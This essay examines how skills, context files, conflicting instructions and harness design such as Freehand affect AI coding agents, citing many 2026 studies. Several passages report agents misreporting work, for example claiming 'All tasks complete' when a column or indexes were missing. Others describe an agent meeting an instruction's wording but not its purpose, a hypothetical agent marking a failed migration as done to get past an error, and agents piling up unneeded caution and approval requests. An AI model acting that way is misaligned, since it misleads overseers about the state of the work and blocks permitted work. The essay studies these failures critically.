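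One of the harnesses, hermes-agent, writes skills for itself after long turns and instructs the model to load any skill that matches the task. With GPT-6 Luna as its model, it loaded a skill on all 175 returns at low and medium reasoning effort, and on 174 of 175 at high effort. Lenton and colleagues compared this harness with a version whose saved files they wiped before every puzzle, and found that the skills produced no measurable savings at any effort setting.

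Most of those skills contained general advice about solving puzzles, but they changed how the agent worked. At low effort with the skills, it called its code tool 2.7 times per puzzle, compared with 15.4 times without them, and it bought more examples on returning puzzles. The code tool lets an agent test a possible rule on the examples before risking a penalty for a wrong answer. The saved files named the current puzzle on 46 of the low-effort returns, and the agent solved 52% of those, compared with 81% of the rest. Those 46 may have involved harder puzzles, and nobody reran them without the files to check.

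A more specific procedure worked well in the same experiment, so Continual-ARC doesn't show that procedures are useless. Lenton and colleagues told the agents to write a program for each rule, check it against every example, save it, and run it first when the puzzle returned. With these instructions, hermes-agent and two other harnesses saved between 62% and 72% of what they would otherwise have spent on new grids with familiar rules, but still saved nothing measurable on unfamiliar rules. The harness could already keep useful knowledge, but its default instructions led the agent to save advice instead of solutions. Lenton and colleagues tested only puzzles, so the result may not apply to work that a model already knows well from training.

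### A finished list and an unfinished task

A checklist gives an agent an easy way to decide that it is done. In one of the 20,574 real sessions analyzed in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent reviewed the checklist in the documentation, the relevant code and some tests, and reported that all ten items were complete. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got a database error because the column for it did not exist.

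*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar case involving a migration. The task required new, rebuilt and recovered tables to have the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But for tables that already had a multi-column key, the code returned early without making sure the indexes existed. Overstated success accounted for 69.3% of the unfaithful claims in that study. Neither study tested whether a written list makes such claims more common, and an agent can overstate its success without one.

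An agent can also follow the wording of an instruction but miss its purpose. In another experiment, Lenton and colleagues told an agent running on GLM-5.3 Flash to build its puzzle programs from a shared library of small, general functions, hoping the library would help with new puzzles. The agent built a library of 75 functions, and all 25 of its saved programs imported it. But 21 of the programs only made a single call to a function that contained the whole solution to one puzzle, and only one function was used by two programs. The agent did no better on new puzzles.

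The shop's step 9 has this weakness. It is a check that the orders page loads, which is easy to confirm, but the page may load even when the new data is missing.

### A database change that is already half applied

The hardest situations for a procedure are those that its author never considered, because it contains no branch for them.

Suppose that yesterday another agent wrote a migration that adds a `delivery_date` column to the shop's orders table and then fills it from the shipping records, a few thousand orders at a time. When it ran on staging, the connection dropped after about a third of the orders had dates. The shop's migration tool marks a migration as done only when it finishes, so this one doesn't appear in its records. Today a user asks a new agent to add delivery dates, and the agent opens the checklist.

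In step 1, the agent reads `schema.sql`, which the shop updates only after a migration has finished. The file shows no delivery date, so the agent plans to add one, and a person approves the plan. In `db/migrations`, the agent finds yesterday's file, but step 3 requires a new file and forbids changes to old ones. It therefore writes a second migration that adds the column if it is missing. No migration was interrupted on the local test database, so both run there in full and the tests pass. In step 8, the agent backs up staging and starts the migrations. The tool runs yesterday's file again from the beginning and fails because the column already exists.

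The fix is a small edit to yesterday's migration, so that it skips adding the column if it already exists and fills in only the orders that still have no date. Step 3 forbids editing old migrations because databases that have already run them would never receive the edit. Here only a disposable test database has finished the migration, so editing it is safe. But the checklist omits the reason for step 3, as it does for step 4, so the agent can't tell that this case is an exception.

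An agent that tries to obey every step might then look for a way around the error. It could mark yesterday's migration as done in the tool's records. The second migration would do nothing because the column already exists. Step 4 allows new columns to be empty, so the database would accept the missing dates, and the orders page would load. The agent would complete all ten steps and hand the change to the engineer on call, even though two-thirds of the orders on staging had no delivery date.

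An agent without the checklist could make the same mistake, and the backup in step 8 at least makes it reversible. The engineer can also add a step for interrupted migrations after seeing one, but that step won't help when two agents change staging at the same time or when the backup fills the disk. A general instruction to stop and report anything unexpected would cover more cases, but it works only if the agent notices the problem, and here nothing looks wrong until step 8.

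Researchers can create such situations on purpose. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) takes tasks that agents can solve and looks for an assumption behind the successful runs, such as a clean starting state or a fixed file path. It then breaks that assumption but keeps the test's requirements the same, so a different solution is still possible. One of its variations involves stale files from earlier work, much like the shop's problem.

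### Changing how the skill is presented

One response is to keep the skill but vary how strongly it directs the agent. In *SKILLALIGN*, Ren, Kang and Zhang (2026) rewrote each skill in several forms: a one-line hint, a short summary of when it applies and what can go wrong, and an ordered workflow with checks. They compared these with the full text and with no skill. The table shows the percentage of 140 simulated household tasks in ALFWorld that agents completed. Each task had the same five skills in every form.

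| Form of the skills | MiniMax M2.7 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 50.7% | 89.3% | 73.6% |
| Full text | 73.6% | 92.9% | 80.7% |
| Hint | 75.0% | 94.3% | 83.6% |
| Compressed summary | 69.3% | 94.0% | 82.9% |
| Ordered workflow | 64.3% | 91.4% | 78.6% |

The ordered workflow was the weakest form for all three models, though it still beat having no skill. On the technical tasks of SkillsBench, the hint was weakest for all three and the compressed summary was best. A short reminder may be enough for moving objects around a house, while technical work may need more detail. Many of the confidence intervals overlap, so the exact ranking is uncertain. A language model wrote the shorter forms, and human reviewers found that 6.7% of the workflows had lost information the task needed, compared with 3.3% of the hints. Some of the workflow's disadvantage may therefore come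 from the rewriting.

Ren and colleagues then trained a small model to choose a form for each task. On ALFWorld, its choices raised the success rate to 78.6%, from 75.0% with the best single form. With skills from a different search method, the rate rose from 71.4% to 76.4%. These gains amount to five and seven more tasks out of 140. The researchers calculated them from the results of earlier runs and did not run the agents again with the chosen forms.

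Choosing perfectly for every task would have reached 92.9% and 85.7%. Those figures are higher than a real selector could achieve, because they are based on the best of several runs, picked after the results were known, and so include every lucky success.

SkillAlign would give the shop only limited help. Its selector chooses once, before the work begins, based on the task description and the agent's first observation. It might show the agent a hint instead of ten steps, which would leave the agent more freedom to repair yesterday's migration. But it can't change that choice when the error appears in step 8.

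### How often skills do harm

None of these studies measures how often these failures occur in ordinary use. Dong and colleagues set out to find failures, added skills to produce more of them, and used one model in one harness, so their 125 failures show only what can go wrong. Zhang and colleagues examined a far larger set of skills, but they inspected the files without running agents on them, so a missing trigger in their data is a risk, not an observed failure.

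Tank and Nama come closer to measuring how often skills make agents fail, because they counted changes in both directions. Across 4,374 runs with skills, agents passed 553 tasks that they had failed without skills and failed 324 that they had passed without them. Every combination of library, model and benchmark had at least two of these new failures. But each condition was run only once, and agents' results vary from run to run, so some results would have changed even without skills. Some of the new failures on spreadsheet tasks were also correct formulas that the grading software couldn't calculate. The skills were machine-written, and the tasks came from benchmarks.

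Paired runs from Jiang, Huang and colleagues show a similar trade-off. Failures in execution and checking fell from 197 without skills to 124 in the 528 runs with them. But failures in a wider group, which includes misused guidance, wrong context and external limits, rose from 19 to 78, cancelling most of that improvement.

Users in one study, however, complained far more often about agents that ignored instructions than about agents that failed to adapt. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that people described when they delegated work to agents. In 13.0% of the reports, the agent had violated an explicit instruction, and in 11.5% it had departed from the expected course of the work. Only 0.5% concerned an agent that failed to adapt when circumstances changed. The study does not examine skills separately, and a user who receives a wrong result may never learn that the agent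 was following an unsuitable step.

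## Conflicting, outdated and excessive instructions

An agent given two contradictory instructions has to break one, so some of the violations users complain about may have been unavoidable. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes such contradictions in transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude Code. Single requests contained conflicting lines such as "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the system prompt, the skills and the user's request disagreed.

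Earlier models often wrote incorrect code comments, so in the older system prompt Anthropic instructed them to write none by default and never more than one short line. Anthropic knew this was a bad rule for some requests, such as when the code was very complex or the user had other preferences, and accepted the trade-off. For newer models, it has replaced the rule with an instruction to match the surrounding code.

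Neither line refers to the other, so the model has to infer from the rest of the context which one should prevail. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but according to Anthropic it had to think more carefully first. A model thinks by generating text, which takes time and money, and the conflict can recur with each function the agent edits. Anthropic doesn't report how much extra thinking this took.

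### Conflicts between instructions of equal rank

Models learn in training to rank system messages above user messages. Wallace and colleagues proposed this ranking in 2024, with tool output last. The ranking helps protect agents from prompt injection, since a hostile web page reaches the model as tool output. It also settles some ordinary conflicts. If the shop's system prompt forbids changes to the production database and a user asks for one, the model should follow the system prompt.

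The ranking can't resolve a conflict between two instructions of the same rank. Claude Code and Codex, for example, each put the user's personal instruction file and the project's context file into one user message (Xu and Wu, 2026, *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*). A single file can also contradict itself. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes a project whose file reserves `packages/ui/components` for new components and then instructs the agent to create them in `packages/components`. An automatic search for such contradictions flagged 28 cases, and a manual check confirmed 16 of them.

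Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested how models choose between conflicting instructions. In one of their 1,080 scenarios, the model has to write a data record while up to five instructions call for different styles of field name, such as `camelCase` and `snake_case`. A reply can follow only one instruction, and a program identifies which. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either, depending on the model. When the instructions were in separate messages, the range was 23% to 63%.

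An instruction's rank affected the models' behavior less than the training scheme implies. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model followed the later lines in most cases. gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained to observe the ranking, followed the policy in most of the cases where it acted at all. Laddha and colleagues also numbered the instructions by priority and told the models that the lower number takes precedence. Even with only two levels, no model followed that rule in as many as 95% of its usable replies.

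The models rarely flagged a conflict. A keyword search found that at most 2.9% of the replies that chose a side mentioned the conflict or hedged. All 14 models were open-weight and most were small, so these percentages may not apply to the frontier models in commercial agents. But the results suggest that the order of two lines in a file can decide which one the agent obeys, even if the author never thought about the order.

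### What context files cost

Instructions have drawbacks even when they don't conflict. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich measured these drawbacks for context files in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), using two sets of Python tasks. The first, SWE-bench Lite, has 300 tasks from popular repositories without context files. The team built the second, CTXBench, from 138 tasks in 12 less-known repositories whose developers had written context files.

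The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each attempted every task once without a context file and once with a file generated by a model using the vendor's recommended command. On CTXBench, they also attempted the tasks with the developers' own file. The table gives average changes relative to runs without a context file.

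| Context file | Tasks | Pass rate | p-value for pass rate | Steps per task | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 points | 0.87 | +2.5 | +20% |
| Machine-written | CTXBench | −2 points | 0.37 | +3.9 | +23% |
| Developer-written | CTXBench | +2.4 points | 0.21 | +3.3 | +19% |

None of the changes in pass rate is statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that context files either help or hurt. But the developers' files beat the machine-written ones by about four points (p = 0.038), though they helped every agent except Claude Code. The added cost varied widely by model. With the developers' file, the cost of a CTXBench task rose from $0.38 to $0.54 for GPT-5.2 but only from $0.18 to $0.19 for GPT-5.1 mini. In an earlier abstract, Gloaguen and colleagues wrote that context files generally reduced success, which may be why some summaries still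 report a loss.

The agents followed the context files. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests, and searched and read more of the repository. Most of the machine-written context files contained an overview of the code, but the overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant files sooner. GPT-5.1 mini sometimes searched for the context file and reread it, even though the text was already in its context.

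GPT-5.2 also used 22% more reasoning tokens with a machine-written file on SWE-bench Lite, and 20% more with a developer's file on CTXBench. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that the extra instructions make the task harder. That fits Anthropic's account of conflicting comments, but the figures cover all the instructions in a file, not just conflicting ones, and some of the extra reasoning may have been useful work such as planning tests.

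A pass rate also doesn't measure everything a context file is for. A team may want its agents to use `uv` because everyone else on the project does, and the tests won't show whether the agents used it. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the files to requirements that an agent can't find elsewhere in the repository, such as unusual conventions.

### Following many rules at once

IFScale, a 2025 study by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, is the best-known measurement of how models follow instructions less reliably as the number of instructions grows. They asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list of 10 to 500 words. According to *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), even the best model included only 68% of the words when the list had 500. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless until the list reached a certain length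 and then declined quickly, while others, such as GPT-4.1, declined steadily from the start. Most of the errors on long lists were omissions.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, ran a similar test on newer models in July 2026. Each model wrote a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present, including a word-count range, a fixed first word and an exact closing sentence. The rest required or banned particular words. The table shows how often an essay obeyed every rule.

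| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

When given 120 or 160 rules, no model produced an essay that followed all of them. Formatting the rules as a bulleted list, plain text, prose or a table didn't prevent this failure. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped some models and hurt others.

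A model can score zero for perfect essays and still follow most of the rules in each one. If a model obeys each of N rules with probability p, and the rules are independent, it obeys all of them with probability pᴺ. A model that keeps each rule 95% of the time would write a perfect essay under 80 rules less than 2% of the time. But compliance with each rule also fell as rules were added. Claude Sonnet 5's result at 10 rules implies that it kept each one about 99.4% of the time, which would give 77% perfect essays at 40 rules. The actual figure was 23.8%, equivalent to about 96.5% per rule. Some of that drop may come from the rules interfering with one another, since a short essay has limited room for dozens of required words.

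An agent's instructions rarely all apply at once. The shop's rule about rollback scripts is irrelevant when the agent edits a web page, so a context file with 80 lines is easier to obey than Eliav's 80 rules. But an agent has to keep following its rules through a long session while doing difficult work. Kutomanov's review covers two studies closer to those conditions. AgentIF tested models on prompts from real agent applications, and the best model fully satisfied fewer than 30% of them. SEQUOR tested whether models could observe constraints through 50-turn conversations. Accuracy fell by more than 11% with one constraint and more than 38% with several.

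In a 2026 study by Mittal, described by Kutomanov, repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt often brought compliance back to between 90% and 100%. Anthropic used to put instructions about tools in both the system prompt and the tool descriptions, but found that it could delete the duplicates for its newest models. Whether repetition is still worthwhile probably depends on the model, and developers have to update every copy when a rule changes.

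### Outdated rules

Many instruction files are never updated. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the configuration files for AI tools had not changed since their first commit. Active projects have outdated instructions too. For 13 days after the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages, one of its skills for agents still listed the dashboard's version as 18.

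A capable model can make such errors hard to notice. In *I Found 85 Problems in My Agent*, Jozefiak (2026) describes switching a personal agent to Claude Fable 5 and finding it faster and more reliable. Jozefiak later read the agent's instruction files line by line and found many problems. Two places still described a browser integration as current, though Jozefiak had retired it months earlier. One guide prescribed password login for a system that accepted only keys. The same rule appeared in four files. Jozefiak argues that a strong model "quietly routes around" a stale instruction and delivers the right result anyway.

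That is one person's impression, and an experiment suggests the opposite. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might require `print()` for status messages while every module used Python's logging system. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project twice, and a script classified the new code. Of the agents' 720 choices, 90.1% matched the instruction file and 4.2% matched the existing code.

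Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still followed the file in most of its choices. In one reply, it said the existing modules went against `CLAUDE.md`. Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 others, it rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

Xu and Wu attribute the result to models giving instructions more weight than tool output. The file arrives as an instruction, and the code arrives as tool output. The agents also had a sensible reason to obey the file. Its `print()` requirement could have been out of date, or it could have reflected a recent decision to move away from logging, and the agents couldn't tell which from the feature request.

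This may also reconcile the experiment with Jozefiak's experience. An agent told to use a deleted tool gets an error as soon as it tries, so it looks for another way. But `print()` still works, so an agent told to use it sees no error. If this is right, strong models work around outdated rules that fail visibly and obey the ones that still run, although nobody has tested the two kinds side by side.

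Xu and Wu remedied the problem in their case by adding a sentence to the user's personal instruction file. It told the agent to follow the existing code where it disagrees with the documentation and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Codex stopped rewriting old modules, and all 160 runs passed their tests. The personal file comes before the project's file in the message, so the order effect that Laddha and colleagues measured may have contributed.

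But the sentence works only if the file is what's outdated, as it was in all 40 projects. When a team has just adopted a new convention, the existing code is outdated instead, and agents would keep copying it. The sentence also can't catch an outdated rule that the code has always followed. The PostgreSQL problem behind the shop's step 4 may no longer exist, but every migration since then has followed the step, so an agent comparing the code with the checklist would find nothing to report.

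### Caution that builds up

Warnings accumulate because each accident gives someone a reason to add one, and few people feel safe deleting a warning whose origin they don't know. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, its November 2026 guide to that model, lists agents that "ask for approvals they don't need, or hold back routine work" among the problems users may see. The guide's recommended remedy, under the heading "Keep caution from piling up", includes removing lines from the system prompt and from the notes and rules that agents carry between sessions.

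Those notes matter because the agent may write some of them itself. Suppose a user at the shop complains that the agent deleted a file, and the agent records that it must always ask before deleting anything. In a later session it asks before removing its own temporary files. The user approves, and the agent notes that this user likes to be consulted. Each note was reasonable when the agent wrote it, but together they make the agent more cautious than anyone decided it should be.

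Emphatic wording can make this worse. Designers used to write lines such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when" because older models tended to underuse tools. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may overuse the tool in response to such lines, and plainer wording fixes the problem. A capitalised warning about approvals could have a similar effect, although Anthropic's example concerns tools.

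Unnecessary approval requests also make the necessary ones less effective. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts and over time stop paying close attention to what they approve. If the shop's agent asks before reading the schema, before running the local tests and before making the backup, the engineer may approve the migration without reading it.

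Adding a rule in the other direction can create a new conflict. Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes stops before a long task is done, so Anthropic suggests adding text that begins "Please avoid stopping while you still owe work the user asked for." But the shop's step 2 requires the agent to stop and wait for a person to approve its plan. An agent given both instructions has to decide whether waiting for approval is a stop it should avoid.

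An agent can better decide when a plan needs approval if it knows why the approval rule exists. Anthropic recommends giving the reason for an instruction, such as banning ellipses because a text-to-speech program will read the reply aloud. A shop could tell its agent that a person must approve any plan that changes the orders table, because a long lock on that table stops sales. The agent could then see that adding a column to an empty test table doesn't need approval.

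### Reading one request in full

Someone who checks the files one at a time will miss many of these conflicts. To find them, a designer can assemble the full context of one real request, in the order the model receives it, and read it through. This also reveals any text that the harness adds. For example, Claude Code inserts a passage ahead of `CLAUDE.md`, reproduced by Xu and Wu, which states that the instructions override default behaviour and that the model must follow them exactly.

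Suppose a user asks the shop's agent to add an optional gift message to each order. A different person could have written each line below, and for a good reason.

| Line in the context | Source | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Complete tasks without pausing for confirmation | System prompt | Step 2 of the checklist requires approval of the plan |
| Every column must have a value | Context file | Step 4 requires new columns to be nullable |
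| Ask before touching staging | User's personal file | Step 8 instructs the agent to run the migration there |
| The full test suite is slow, so run only the order tests | Agent's memory | Step 7 requires the full suite |

In the first conflict, the system prompt outranks the checklist, so the agent would skip an approval that the engineer wanted. In the second, the agent might follow whichever line comes first, or spend time weighing them. The user's rule about staging may be left over from an old accident or may be a limit that still matters, and only the user knows which. Someone at the shop has to make these decisions, then delete the rejected line or state when each one applies.

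An agent can do much of the searching for these problems. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* offers a prompt that has the agent read all its instruction files, quote both sides of every contradiction, and change nothing until a person has seen the list. Asking explicitly is important. The models that Laddha and colleagues tested hardly ever reported a conflict unprompted, whereas both agents in Xu and Wu's experiment reported conflicts in every run once their instructions required it. Claude Code's `/doctor` command also reviews skills and context files for excess.

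Searching for contradictions misses false statements that nothing else contradicts, so Jozefiak had the agent test each claim against the live system by checking that a path existed or a command ran. Five agents then searched the documents outside the 18 core files for references to retired tools and returned 85 findings. When Jozefiak ran the cleaned-up system on its ordinary jobs, the first run failed because one correction had broken the program that reads the agent's memory.

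## Giving the agent tools, context and memory instead of steps

Designers must work constantly to keep instruction files consistent and current, but they can avoid much of this work by writing fewer steps. The agent still needs a way to act, a description of its surroundings, a record of what it has done, and some idea of what its work costs. Freehand, a harness that Microsoft Research and three Chinese universities released in December 2026, provides little beyond these. *Freehand* (Zeng, Zhao et al., 2026) argues that a harness should provide a shell, a memory and a meter, and leave every other decision to the model.

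### The four parts of Freehand

Freehand's prompt is about 200 words long. It describes the agent's environment and contains no plan or order of steps. The table compares Freehand with two commercial harnesses, using counts from *Microsoft's Freehand Beats Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI* (Faisal, 2026) and *FreeHand Agent Harness Explained* (alokrm, 2026).

| Harness | Fixed text before the task | Tools | When the conversation gets long |
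|---|---|---|---|
| Freehand | About 350 tokens | 1 | The model edits its own history |
| Claude Code | About 8,500 tokens | 22 | The harness summarises it near the limit |
| Codex | About 15,100 tokens | 23 | The harness summarises it at 90% of the limit |

The single tool is bash, a standard command shell that lets the model read, search and edit files, and write and run programs. The model sets a time limit for each command, or runs the command in the background while it does something else. Most harnesses fix the limit in advance to protect the agent from commands that hang, for instance while waiting for input that will never come. But a fixed limit also stops commands that are merely slow. The model is more likely to tell hung commands from slow ones, because it can take into account whether the command lists a folder or starts a long build.

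Freehand keeps the conversation in a file, `transcript.json`, which the model can edit with the same shell. After fixing a bug, for example, it can delete the thousands of lines of test output it used to find the bug and keep one line on the cause. Automatic compaction is available but off by default. A harness that compacts at a fixed threshold may do so mid-task and discard something the agent is about to need.

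After every turn, the meter shows the size of the context, the share of it that the provider has cached, the cost so far in dollars, and the time elapsed. The cached share affects the cost because providers usually charge much less for text at the start of the context that has not changed since the previous call. Editing the middle of the context removes that discount from everything after the edit for one call.

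Whether deleting old text from an agent's context saves money depends on how much work is left, which the model can estimate but a fixed threshold doesn't account for. Suppose cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, and an agent with a 100,000-token context deletes a 20,000-token log that starts 10,000 tokens in. The next call costs as much as 71,000 tokens at the normal price, because the 10,000 tokens before the log are still cached but the 70,000 after it are not. Without the deletion, it would have cost as much as 10,000. Each later call costs the equivalent of 2,000 fewer tokens, so the deletion saves money only if at least 31 more calls follow.

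### The bitter lesson

Zeng and colleagues base their design on the "bitter lesson", a phrase from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had built their own knowledge of the problem into their programs, which helped at first. As computing power became cheaper, programs that relied on the general methods of search and learning overtook these programs.

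The built-in knowledge in a harness consists of workflow instructions, specialised tools, time limits and rules about what to remember, all chosen before the model sees the task. Zeng and colleagues call such presets a "crutch" for weaker models and a "cage" for frontier models, the most capable ones available at the time.

In *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses*, Zunic makes the same argument about agents that use web browsers. The first version of Zunic's product, Browser Use, contained thousands of lines of code for finding and clicking page elements. The newer design gives the model direct access to the protocol programs use to control Chrome, along with a `SKILL.md` file and a few Python helpers. If a helper is missing, the model writes it. Zunic still leaves room for limits, advising "Maximal action space, then restrict".

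The analogy with Sutton's examples holds only for knowledge about *how* to do something. A better model may not need the shop's instruction to run the local tests before it touches staging, because it can work that out. But the shop still has to tell even a very capable model that only the engineer on call may change the production database. So the argument gives the shop good reason to cut much of its checklist, but little reason to cut its limits, its goal or its local facts.

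### Freehand against other harnesses

Zeng and colleagues compared Freehand with first-party harnesses, which the models' own developers ship. They ran each model in Freehand and in its first-party harness: GPT-6 Astra in Codex, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and Gemini 4 Carbon in Gemini CLI. The tasks came from five benchmarks, and Antipov (2026) lists their sizes in *Хватит командовать нейросетями* ("Stop ordering neural networks around"). Terminal-Bench 4 supplied 63 tasks in system administration and security, Terminal-Bench Science 70 in scientific computing, and Agents' Last Exam 105 in research and engineering. OSWorld 2.1 supplied 108 tasks on an Ubuntu desktop, and AutomationBench 600 in office automation.

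The researchers tested 11 of the 15 possible pairings of model and benchmark. Freehand scored higher than the first-party harness in all 11, by an average of 5.1 percentage points, and cost 49% less. If the harnesses were equally good and the pairings independent, the chance of Freehand scoring higher in all 11 would be 1 in 2,048. The pairings share models and tasks, so they aren't fully independent, but luck is still an unlikely explanation. In a controlled rerun, the other harnesses took 17% to 62% longer than Freehand.

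The widest margin was on OSWorld 2.1. According to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra passed 76.2% of the tasks in Freehand at $3.96 per task, and 68.3% in Codex at $14.94. Across all settings, the mean cost per task was $3.23 in Freehand and $6.70 in the first-party harnesses. If those means weight each setting equally, GPT-6 Astra's OSWorld result alone accounts for more than a quarter of the total saving. A team whose agents never use a desktop would probably save less.

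Freehand also beat three harnesses from other developers (OpenCode, Pi and DeepSeek Harness) and a harness that has only a shell but fixes the workflow and the time limits. The last comparison is useful because both designs have the same number of tools. mini-SWE-agent, the harness of about 100 lines, is also a shell-only harness with fixed limits, and it stops any command after 30 seconds. Antipov describes a task with a long computation where this limit led the model to check on a running process 334 times. Each check required another model call, and the task cost $70.77. In Freehand, the model allowed a single command up to 24 minutes and finished the task for $2.28. This is an extreme case, but it shows that even a very small harness can prescribe how the model works, and that this can be expensive.

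With lower-tier models, however, alokrm found that the first-party harnesses did better by 5 to 7 points, which is as large as Freehand's average lead with frontier models. micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, found a similar pattern in another company's data. The harness that saves money on an expensive model may therefore lower the pass rate when routine work is sent to a cheaper one.

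Other studies have found smaller differences between harnesses. In *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks, the choice of harness had little overall effect on the pass rate but a large effect on how agents worked. All eleven models with complete results read more file text in Claude Code than they did on average across harnesses. Runs averaged 192,000 input tokens in Pi, a lean harness, and 500,000 in Claude Code.

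*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the same 80 tasks, running each model in its own developer's harness and in deepagents, which is independent of both developers. Neither model did clearly better in either harness. Opus scored 1.25 points lower in its developer's harness, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.0 points lower to 7.5 higher, so the test could have missed a gap the size of Freehand's. deepagents cost an estimated 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as the developers' harnesses, although missing usage records leave the cost comparison for Opus unresolved. But deepagents is not a minimal harness, so its higher cost is weak evidence against a design like Freehand's.

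The cost saving is therefore easier to believe than the accuracy gain. ShellBench's token counts and Freehand's prices are both lower with lean harnesses, because a shorter prompt and fewer calls leave less text to pay for. The 5.1-point accuracy gain rests on one set of experiments with three models, and may depend on those benchmarks including long, difficult jobs in which a bad preset has time to do damage.

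### What each part contributes

To find out why Freehand did better, Zeng and colleagues changed parts of it and ran it again. Antipov reports two of these tests. When the researchers added Codex's system prompt and specialised tools, the score on the research and engineering tasks fell from 67.5% to 63.7%, a drop of about four tasks out of 105, and the average cost rose by 68%. When they switched off the model's control over its own history, accuracy changed much less. They concluded that most of the benefit came from letting the model choose its strategy and methods.

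The first test changed the prompt and the tools together, so the harm could come from either, and a designer can't tell from it whether to delete the instructions or the tools first. Neither test measures the effect of the meter on its own.

Wang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, kept the agent's loop fixed and varied its planning, tools and handling of long contexts one at a time, in 176 matched settings with four models. Context management mattered more as the space for context shrank, and most of its benefit came from preventing failures caused by context overflow. This may explain why the model's control over its history added so little in Freehand, since an agent has little reason to edit its history when the task fits comfortably in the context.

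In the most efficient method Wang tested, the harness first removed old material by simple rules and asked a model for a summary only if that was not enough. Some versions let the agent recover what the harness had removed, but agents rarely did so and were no more accurate. A designer who isn't ready to let a model edit its own history can use this method instead.

Wang's results on planning fit Freehand less well. For stronger models, a planning component barely changed accuracy but reduced cost, apparently because it changed when agents stopped. Freehand saved money by dropping prescribed workflows. The two findings are compatible if a brief request for a plan helps an agent recognize when it has finished, while a long workflow gives it extra work. Still, Wang's result is a reason to measure the effect of a planning instruction before deleting it.

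An agent that returns to the same project also needs memory that lasts between sessions, and the Continual-ARC results suggest that it is better to store working programs there than general advice. For the shop, that would mean keeping the script that filled in the last new column, with a note on what it was for, rather than a list of lessons about migrations.

### A 35-second build with a 20-second limit

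A test from Workloft, which runs a fleet of AI agents, shows the effect of a single preset most clearly. For *The harness that decides least wins*, Alfred and Bob (2026) spent an evening checking a small part of the argument for Freehand. (Bob appears to be one of the agents.) They built two harnesses and ran Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 in both.

The prescriptive harness required the agent to explore, plan, implement and verify, in that order. It had four tools, stopped every command after 20 seconds, cut output to 2,000 characters and compacted old tool results. The minimal harness prescribed no workflow. It had a single shell tool with a time limit that the model could set up to 300 seconds, offered an optional notes file and showed a meter after every command.

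Seven of the eight tasks were small jobs, such as fixing a bug, parsing a log or finding one configuration file among 240. The eighth was a build that took 35 seconds. In the prescriptive harness, the build timed out after 20 seconds. Retrying produced the same timeout, so the agent had to work around the limit, for instance by running the build in the background and checking on it later. Both models spent 8 to 10 turns on this. In the minimal harness, both chose a longer limit and finished in three turns, at about a fifth of the cost.

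Each model attempted every task twice in each harness, which makes 64 runs.

| Model | Harness | Passed | Average turns | Cost of 16 runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | Prescriptive | 14 of 16 | 5.4 | $0.190 | 15.4 seconds |
| Haiku 5.5 | Minimal | 16 of 16 | 4.1 | $0.141 | 10.6 seconds |
| Opus 5.5 | Prescriptive | 15 of 16 | 5.1 | $0.774 | 22.2 seconds |
| Opus 5.5 | Minimal | 16 of 16 | 3.8 | $0.584 | 14.3 seconds |

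Agents passed every ordinary task in both harnesses, so all three failures came from the slow build. They completed it in one of four attempts under the prescriptive harness's fixed time limit, and in all four attempts when the model chose the limit. This sample is tiny, and even if the harness had made no difference, there would be a 1 in 14 chance of all three failures falling under the fixed limit. The result is convincing mainly because the build plainly needs more time than that limit allows.

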